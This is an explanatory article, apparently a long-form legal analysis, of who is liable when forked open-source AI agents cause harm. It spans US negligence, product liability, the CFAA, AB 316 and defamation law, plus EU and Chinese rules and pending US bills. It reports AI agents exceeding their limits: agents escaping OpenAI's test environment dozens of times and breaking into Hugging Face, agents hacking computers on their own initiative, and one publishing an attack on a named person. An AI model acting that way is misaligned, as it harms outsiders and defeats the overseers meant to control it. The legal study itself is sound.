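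The unknown cause is also a problem, because an injured person must normally show that a particular defendant's carelessness probably caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a third man. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. The customer could ask for the same treatment, but she would first have to prove that the skill author and the model provider had both been careless. Her claim against the company is simpler, because the missing approval step matters whether the skill or the model produced the bad request.

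More harms become foreseeable as people learn more about agents. *AI Agents & Liability*, a 2024 position paper, proposes using technical research to identify foreseeable harms and reasonable steps developers can take against them. On that view, a company that sells a fork would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable if the upstream project had published an advisory about the flaw it exploited months earlier. A jury might expect less of a hobbyist, who has less time to follow advisories.

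A 1997 federal law also shields people who volunteer for a non-profit from most claims of ordinary negligence. It doesn't shield the non-profit itself, and a loose group of programmers may not count as a non-profit.

### The Hand formula and a default sandbox

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for how much care is enough. A precaution is required if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss.

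Suppose a publisher could turn on a sandbox by default at a cost of $50,000 a year, and that 40,000 copies of the agent are in use. In any year, each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost $20,000 and that the sandbox would prevent. The expected yearly saving is

40,000 × 1/10,000 × $20,000 = $80,000.

If all 40,000 copies keep the sandbox, it saves $80,000. This is more than the $50,000 it costs, so a publisher who leaves it out is careless under the formula. If the holders of half the copies remove the sandbox, it protects only 20,000 copies and saves $40,000, so the publisher no longer has to provide it. The same is true whenever fewer than 25,000 copies keep the sandbox.

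It seems odd that carelessness downstream should lower the standard upstream, but the people who remove the sandbox fare worse under the formula. Removing a working sandbox saves a company with 1,000 customers almost nothing in development costs and adds $2,000 a year in expected losses.

The result also depends on how costs are counted. If the $50,000 were a one-off cost, the sandbox would pay for itself in 15 months even with half the copies unprotected. But a sandbox also annoys users. If that annoyance were valued at just $1.25 a year for each of the 40,000 operators, the total cost in the first example would rise to $100,000, and the publisher could leave the sandbox out.

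A court probably wouldn't do this arithmetic. California's standard jury instructions are based on what a reasonably careful person would have done and contain no formula. Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of the formula, acknowledged in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that juries might have to go on making rough judgements. The publisher of an open agent would have particular trouble supplying the numbers, because it doesn't know how many copies are running and nobody has measured how often they cause accidents.

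Lawyers would more likely argue about what comparable projects do. Someone suing OpenClaw's publisher could point out that Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. The publisher could reply that a coding agent is easier to confine than a personal assistant. But the publisher couldn't rely entirely on other assistants having the same weakness. Hand also held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can be careless. The court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, even though few tugboats had them.

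### Whether free code is a product

Under product liability law, an injured person would not always have to prove carelessness. A business that sells a product with a manufacturing defect is liable no matter how careful it was. Claims about design or warnings are usually closer to negligence claims, since they often depend on whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonable.

The first of the volunteers' two defences is that code isn't a product. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product mainly as a tangible object, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have begun to apply this idea to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over a chatbot app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The state of Florida's suit against OpenAI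 also treats ChatGPT as a product, an approach The Decoder calls unusual in *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Both cases, however, involve commercial services.

The second defence is stronger. Strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, and the volunteers don't sell anything. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued a foundation over a tool that helped New Jersey's judges decide whom to release before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool wasn't a product, partly because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially. The decision isn't binding precedent, and the mother hadn't contested that point on appeal, but the foundation's position resembles that of volunteers who publish code for free.

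A publisher that charges nothing can still be a distributor, as a business can when it hands out free samples to attract customers. A company that gives away an agent so that people will pay for its language model looks more like that business than like a group of hobbyist volunteers. The company in the invented case clearly sells something, so its main argument would be that software isn't a product.

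Even winning on both points might not help a plaintiff much, because strict product liability covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but not the lost money or the false accusation.

Failure-to-warn claims may be more useful. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects people to argue that vendors failed to warn about the foreseeable risks of letting an agent act by itself. The customer could make that argument against the company, which sold her an assistant without mentioning that the original asked for approval.

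### What an "as is" disclaimer covers

The MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim, whether in contract or tort (the branch of law that covers negligence, product liability and defamation). If the company sued the volunteers over a bug, this disclaimer would probably defeat most of its claims, because the company copied the code under the licence, is used to reading such terms and paid nothing.

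The disclaimer is weaker against the customer, who bought the assistant from the company and may never have seen the volunteers' licence. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that people who downloaded free software hadn't agreed to terms they could find only by scrolling below the download button. The company probably has its own terms, which the customer may have accepted by clicking a button, and those could limit what she recovers. But California doesn't let a business use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and courts there have refused to enforce some releases from gross negligence.

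The disclaimer gives the volunteers no defence against the accused person's claim, because the accused person never agreed to it. A contract between two people can't take away a third person's right to sue, just as a driver can't avoid liability to pedestrians by signing an agreement with the car's previous owner. The volunteers could still make all the arguments about duty and intervening causes.

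### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. Contracts the agent makes can bind the principal. An employer must also pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

If this rule applied to the assistant, the accused person would only have to show that a human assistant who posted the same accusation would have been careless, not that the customer was. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing staff with software.

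The usual legal view, set out in the *Restatement* on agency, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, because only a person can be an agent. In *Who is responsible for agentic AI*, the law firm Clifford Chance also considers agency law a poor fit for AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies principal-agent analysis to language models, but describes this as an initial attempt.

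The difference matters less when a business makes promises through software. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused his claim and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, so it didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but the same argument would probably fail there too.

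### The false accusation

A person who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else. A private person usually also has to prove at least negligence. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth, which is nearly impossible if the defendant never saw the statement.

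The accusation appeared under the customer's name, but she didn't write it or know about it. Whether she was careless depends, for example, on how much she knew about the assistant's mistakes and whether she could have turned off posting. Her position would be much worse if she found the post and left it up. The same would be true of an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who left an agent running for days after it published an attack on a named person.

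She might also have a defence under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects providers and users of online services from liability as the publisher of information somebody else provided. California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that this covers an ordinary person who reposts another person's text. If the accusation came word for word from the skill, the customer could argue that the skill's author provided it. The argument is weaker if the model composed the accusation from her files while carrying out her request, and courts haven't settled who provides the words in that case.

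The social network can rely on Section 230 more safely. The model provider probably can't rely on it, because its own model produced the text, although this too is unsettled. A provider may still win on other grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had generated a false accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist who received the accusation hadn't believed it. People who read an agent's post see no such warning and may not know that software wrote it.

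### Intent and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation and obtain information. It is also a crime under the act to intentionally cause damage by knowingly sending code. People who suffer a loss can also sue under it, usually only if the loss is at least $5,000.

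The customer authorised the assistant to use her computer, so the company probably didn't break this law when the assistant deleted her photographs. A skill author who deliberately hid a deletion command in the skill may well have broken it, but one who wrote a careless instruction didn't intend any damage. The volunteers are safer still, because the law doesn't let an injured person sue a publisher for negligent software design.

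Liability is harder to determine when an agent breaks into someone else's computer on its own initiative, for example by hacking the electricity company to get a bill it couldn't find. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They suggested that a company might be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks.

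This theory has a gap, because the provision they cite requires intentional access. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness is enough only for the damage. Their two precedents don't fill the gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program that spread across thousands of computers and did more damage than he expected, but he had meant it to enter those computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars. Neither case involved a program entering computers that the defendant had tried to keep it out of.

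A prosecutor who charges a company faces a similar problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* explains that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and that an AI has no intent in the usual criminal-law sense. If no employee wanted the intrusion, the prosecutor has a weak case unless someone knew what the agent was doing and let it continue. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. The order could lead to more prosecutions, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

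### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 bars the argument that Air Canada tried. Since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The three verbs fit a chain of forks well, since the model provider developed AI, the company modified it and the customer used it. The volunteers' position is less certain, because the section defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, and a harness can't do this without a model. The volunteers might argue that they published only the software around an AI. A court could reply that the harness and the model form one system, which seems the more natural reading once someone has connected them.

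The section removes a defense but doesn't create a new right to sue. The injured person still has to prove negligence or another claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses said in *AB 316* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had used the defense successfully. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants could still present such evidence.

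So the volunteers can't defend themselves by saying "the agent did it", but they can argue that they couldn't have foreseen that the company would remove the approval step. This distinction may be hard to apply, because a company is also allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, and that sounds much like blaming the agent.

Evidence that other people were at fault can change who pays. Suppose the customer spends $10,000 on recovering her files, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 20% to a careless skill author whom nobody can find, and 20% to her. In California, any defendant at fault is generally liable for the whole economic loss except the injured person's own share, so she could collect $8,000 from the company, including the missing author's $2,000. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she would get $6,000 from the company.

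Srinivasan (2026) criticises AB 316 for assuming a simple chain in which one party builds a system, another deploys it and a third uses it. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had different cases in mind, such as chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). In those cases the company is easy to identify, but AB 316 doesn't help someone who can't find out who modified an agent.

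### The suits against OpenAI

The first major test of AB 316 may come from the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI's company and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

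LASST wasn't the victim, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge a business practice that breaks another law if they can show a loss of their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hadn't acted.

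The group wants an order that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, directly or through agents. It isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling on the claims had been reported by early December.

The case could depend on whether OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 prevents OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI's employees knew. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that they either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. Its best evidence may come from the weeks before the break-in. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July, after agents had used it to reach the internet, and resumed the tests two days later. This could show that OpenAI knew its agents might escape again, but it is weaker evidence that anyone knew they would enter Hugging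 Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that avoid part of this problem. In a suit of 16 November, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights) and of misleading people about its safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

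Bonta wants a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Neither suit will settle whether an open-source publisher is liable. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and held the records, whereas a publisher usually learns about a harmful copy from the news, if at all. A ruling on foreseeability could still affect publishers who have received repeated reports of the same kind of accident.

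### Could nobody be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks an agent might do something that the law would punish if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, take the opposite view and argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports both views in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

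Weil's worry is easiest to see with a careful operator. Suppose she uses a sandbox, keeps the approval step and installs every update, but her agent finds an unknown flaw, escapes and wipes a stranger's server. She didn't intend the intrusion, so the CFAA probably doesn't apply. She took reasonable care, so she wasn't negligent. AB 316 stops her from blaming the agent, but she doesn't need that defense, because the stranger can't prove she did anything wrong. If the publisher and the model provider were equally careful, the stranger bears the loss.

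In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk. American law already leaves the victims of many blameless accidents without compensation. This case differs because a person who deliberately wiped the server would be liable, but an agent can wipe it without anyone having intended that. Courts impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and a plaintiff could ask them to extend it to running powerful agents, but no court appears to have done so.

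Under existing law, creators are mostly liable only for carelessness, defects or deliberate wrongs. Bessent's statement to Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate" goes too far as a description of that law. According to *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026), the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko makes the more limited claim that existing law already holds whoever deployed the agent responsible. That would give the accused person in the invented case somebody to sue, but it wouldn't help the customer, who deployed the assistant herself.

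Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a position between the two, finding that AI mostly fits traditional tort law. According to the summary of his view in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, only complex systems and systems that benefit third parties raise distinctive problems, and these call for targeted changes. A forked agent that combines a stranger's skill with another company's model could well count as a complex system.

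Existing law works reasonably well in the invented case because an identifiable company removed a safeguard and sold the result. It would work much less well if a hobbyist with no money had published the same fork for free, and the customer might then win her case but collect nothing.

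## What European and Chinese rules require

If the company in the invented case sold its assistant in Germany, the customer could seek the cost of her lost photographs under a new EU law on defective products. She would have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The volunteers who published the original code would probably owe her nothing under that law, because they gave the code away.

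The law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new rules apply to products that a business first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December. Products supplied before then stay under the old rules, so suppose the company starts selling in January 2027.

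### When free code counts as commercial

The directive now treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the seller's servers, but it exempts open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes users' personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting code in a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit generally isn't either.

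The volunteers fit this exemption well. They might also rely on the directive's preamble, which treats "the mere source code of software" as information and so not a product. That argument is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether an agent that installs with a single command is still mere source code.

Giving a product away doesn't guarantee the exemption, because a business that does so for business reasons is still supplying it commercially. A company that offers a free agent to attract customers for its paid language model therefore has a weaker claim to the exemption than the volunteers. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own software, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that he wouldn't count on the exemption for a free tool on his company's website, though he isn't sure.

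The exemption also covers only this directive. Anyone the agent harms can still sue the volunteers under national law if they were careless.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

A business that builds free code into its product is liable for defects in that code as well as its own. If a bug left in by the volunteers deleted the photographs, the company would have to pay, and the directive gives it no claim against the volunteers.

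The company is probably liable for the language model too. The directive treats an online service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and the company chose the model and connected it. The model's provider may also be liable, in which case the customer can claim the full amount from either. But a seller isn't responsible for a component just because its product can connect to it, or because it recommended a brand. A seller whose customers choose their own model, as OpenClaw's users do, is therefore liable for less. The same rule probably applies to the stranger's skill.

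Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product and then supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define "substantial". If they don't, the modification has to meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

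Removing the approval step clearly increases the risk. Whether it changes the assistant's "performance" is debatable, although an assistant that pays bills without asking behaves differently from one that asks.

The company can't avoid liability by winning that argument. The volunteers never placed a product on the market, so the company's assistant is a new product and the company is its manufacturer. The distinction matters more for a business that modifies another company's paid agent, because that business can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect. A business that starts from the free code doesn't seem to have this defence.

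### The photographs, the money and the accusation

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally.

The photographs are private data, so the customer can claim the cost of recovering them. According to Januschewsky, the new rules also no longer make injured people bear 500 euros of property damage themselves. The customer gets nothing if she can restore the files from a backup for free, or if she also used them for work. Compensation for distress depends on national law, and German courts rarely award anything for sentimental value, so her claim may be limited to the cost of data recovery.

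The 8,000 euros are a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The customer could demand the money back from whoever received it. She could also sue the company for breach of contract, and German law would then presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

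Damage to a person's reputation isn't covered either. The accused person could use the directive only if the accusation caused a medically recognised psychological injury. They wouldn't need to have bought the assistant, since anyone injured by a defective product can claim. However, no court has decided whether an agent's false statement can lead to liability in this way. Otherwise they would have to rely on German law protecting personal reputation, under which they could have a false statement removed without proving fault, but damages usually require fault.

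### How the burden of proof can shift

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The volunteers' safer version isn't enough on its own to prove a defect. The company can't rely on a warning in the manual to make an unsafe product safe. It also can't blame the agent's autonomy, because according to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

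Once the customer has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Deleting family photographs while tidying files might count as an obvious malfunction, although the company would reply that the customer had asked the assistant to clear up her files.

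If the case is so complex that she would face excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its link to the damage, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can still try to disprove any of these presumptions.

These rules would help her more than American law does when nobody knows whether the skill or the model caused the deletion. If the assistant was defective, the company's liability isn't reduced even if the skill's author also contributed to the deletion. But her own carelessness can reduce what she recovers, and the company might argue that installing a stranger's skill was careless.

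Missing records could still weaken a claimant's case, since the company can disclose only evidence it has. But the court presumes a product is defective if the law requires it to keep logs and it can't. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many products to record security-related activity, so a company that removes logging from a fork could make itself easier to sue.

The company can't use its terms of sale to limit its liability to the customer under the directive. The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard here, because agents that delete the wrong files are a well-known problem. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany keeps this defence and Finland excludes it.

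A seller that can still update its product can be liable for harm from a flaw it failed to patch, even if the flaw appeared after the sale. It isn't liable when the customer ignored an available update. This liability normally lasts for ten years after the product first went on the market, so a company that sells a fork and then stops merging fixes risks liability long after the sale.

### Which countries have changed their laws

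EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The remaining five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

Germany has since finished its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October. Austria is likely to be late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December Januschewsky had found no government bill in parliament.

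A delay matters because an injured person generally can't use a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. An Austrian customer might therefore have a weaker claim than a German one in early 2027, even if both bought the same assistant on the same day.

The national laws may also differ in ways the directive doesn't allow. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption easier to get in complex cases. The directive mostly forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether such wording is allowed.

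### The Cyber Resilience Act's three positions

The Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it happens, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires security work beforehand. The Act applies in every EU country without national legislation. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and it treats the people behind open-source software in one of three ways.

| Position | Who holds it | Main duties | Maximum fine |
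|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Someone who writes code but doesn't control the project or its releases | None | None |
| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer | Maintain a security policy, cooperate with authorities, report some exploited flaws and incidents | None |
| Manufacturer | A person or company that puts the software on the market commercially | Assess risks, choose secure default settings, repair flaws, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

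On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance on who counts as a manufacturer of open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), someone who charges for the software is its manufacturer. Someone who gives it away but uses it to make money from other products can be one too. Selling support separately doesn't make a publisher a manufacturer. Neither does a donation link, even if donations exceed costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get access.

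An organisation that offers both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one and a manufacturer for the paid one. An individual who offers both has no duties for the free version.

The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward because it is an organisation, it charges nothing for the code, and companies such as Microsoft build products on its work. It would become a manufacturer if it started selling its own version. OpenAI is probably a manufacturer in the case of Codex, because it gives away the code but earns money from the models that Codex uses. The volunteers in the invented case have no legal organisation, so they probably aren't even stewards.

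### What a company owes for a paid fork

A company that sells a fork is a manufacturer under the Act and has the full set of duties, none of which the MIT licence imposes. It has to check the free code it uses, although it doesn't have to make the original project comply with the Act. If it finds a flaw in that code, it has to tell the maintainers and should share any repair it has written.

The company also has to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. OpenClaw guarantees only a month of support for its extended-stable releases, so the company would have to keep moving to newer releases or write its own patches.

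According to Orrick, software that runs remotely usually falls outside the Act. A company that runs OpenClaw on its own servers and lets customers use it through a browser might therefore avoid these duties, although it could still be liable for a defective product. But if customers have to install an app that depends on those servers, the servers probably count as part of the product.

The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The duties also cover products already on sale. Most of OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories wouldn't require a report unless a seller learned that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

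Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The steward's duties, including the duty to report, are in a separate article of the Act, and on a literal reading they begin then too.

Under the Act's own rule, an update may count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risks or affects its compliance with the Act. Removing an approval step would probably count, since it lets a hijacked agent spend money or delete files without anyone noticing in time. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. If the change doesn't affect the security of the product as a whole, they are responsible only for the parts they changed.

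The Commission is more lenient about older products. If someone substantially modifies a product from before the December 2027 deadline, no one has to bring the whole product up to the new standard. This spares companies from redesigning old software, but it could mean that only the new parts of some agents meet the standard.

### Open-source exemptions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the main law on what AI developers may build and sell, exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, with three exceptions. The exemption doesn't cover banned practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, or systems that their provider releases for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Open-source systems must also follow the Act's transparency rules, under which people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI.

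The transparency exception matters most for a personal assistant. When your agent messages your brother, he may be entitled to know that software wrote the message. The duty to tell him falls on the agent's provider, even if the agent is released under a free licence. But a fork's maintainer can remove the notice and may be hard to find.

A general assistant isn't usually high-risk, but giving it a new purpose can make it high-risk. If the company in the invented case sold its fork as a recruitment tool, the company, not the volunteers, would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

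The EU AI Act has a separate, narrower exemption for open-weight models. Their developers don't have to give regulators and other companies detailed technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The largest open-weight models could lose the exemption because it doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

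According to the AI Act's preamble, a developer can lose the open-source exemptions by making money from technical support for the software. Under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, however, selling support separately does not make the software commercial. A small company that publishes a free agent and charges for help with it could therefore count as commercial under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

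The bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the high-risk rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

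### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

None of these laws helps much with the lost 8,000 euros or the false accusation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, that might have done more. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. An injured person would still have had to prove that a company had broken a duty of care, but the court could then have presumed that this breach caused the AI's harmful output.

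The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

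Kokalari's answer doesn't cover compensation. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies, but it gives an injured person no right to damages. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. Forks make this even harder because some contributors may be unpaid or anonymous.

### China's limits on users

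In March 2026 Chinese authorities instead restricted some of OpenClaw's users. Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check them and possibly have them removed.

Rules like China's work on forks as well as on the original agent, because a bank can check its own computers without knowing who wrote the code, and a fork maintainer can't remove the bank's restrictions. European duties on manufacturers are hard to enforce against an anonymous publisher. But the Chinese notices applied only to organisations that the state could instruct, so they didn't protect people running agents at home. They also didn't settle who should pay if an agent caused harm.

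At about the same time, the local governments of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, and the city of Wuxi offered grants and other support to businesses that build on OpenClaw. The subsidies and the restrictions can be reconciled, since a mistake by an agent inside a large bank could affect millions of customers, while a start-up has far less to lose. The subsidies could still undermine the restrictions if those start-ups later sell their agents to the banks.

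## Proposals to change who pays

Four American proposals would change who pays when AI causes harm. Three are federal, and Congress has passed none of them. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The fourth is a model bill that a campaign group offers to state legislatures.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Harm covered | Standard | Modified or open code |
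|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, Senate bill, September 2025 | Developers, and sometimes the people who use or operate the system | Injury, property damage, distress, financial and reputational loss | Carelessness or a broken promise, plus strict liability for dangerous defects | No exemption for free code; an operator who substantially modifies a system is liable as a developer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents | Damage or loss from hacking | Recklessness for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Unclear |
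| CLAIM Act, House discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care | Unclear |
| ARCH Act, model state bill, July 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophes, such as 100 deaths | Strict liability | Developers who release weights answer for foreseeable harm for five years; harness publishers are exempt |

### The AI LEAD Act and the MIT licence

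U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as damaged property, so it could apply to the photographs, the 8,000 euros and the false accusation. Strict product liability in America usually covers at most the photographs.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, even for personal use. The volunteers would qualify as developers even though they sell nothing. They also couldn't easily argue that a harness isn't AI, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes any software tool that helps carry out actions by computational methods.

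The volunteers would have one special defence, which is that a developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused by a substantial modification alone. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. The MIT licence authorises every change, and anyone who publishes an approval step can anticipate that somebody will remove it. Read literally, the bill would therefore deny most open-source publishers its main protection for upstream developers. The volunteers could reply that a copyright licence gives permission to copy code, not approval of whatever people do to it. Congress could settle the point by adding a sentence to the bill.

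The company would be liable under either reading, because it codes and sells its own version. An operator who removes the approval step at home would be a "deployer", the bill's term for someone who uses or operates a system. A deployer who makes a substantial modification is liable as if they had developed the system. If the licence counts as authorisation, that rule wouldn't apply to the operator either.

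Another rule, which could surprise ordinary users, lets the court hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's reach or can't be held liable for some other reason. If the company went out of business, the person falsely accused could sue the customer for a defect in the assistant, even if the customer had been careful. The customer could try to recover the money from the company, but it would have none. This rule gives operators a good reason to avoid forks by anonymous maintainers, though few people would know about it when they installed one. It also seems to assume that each product has one developer, and leaves unclear what happens when the company is bankrupt but the volunteers are not.

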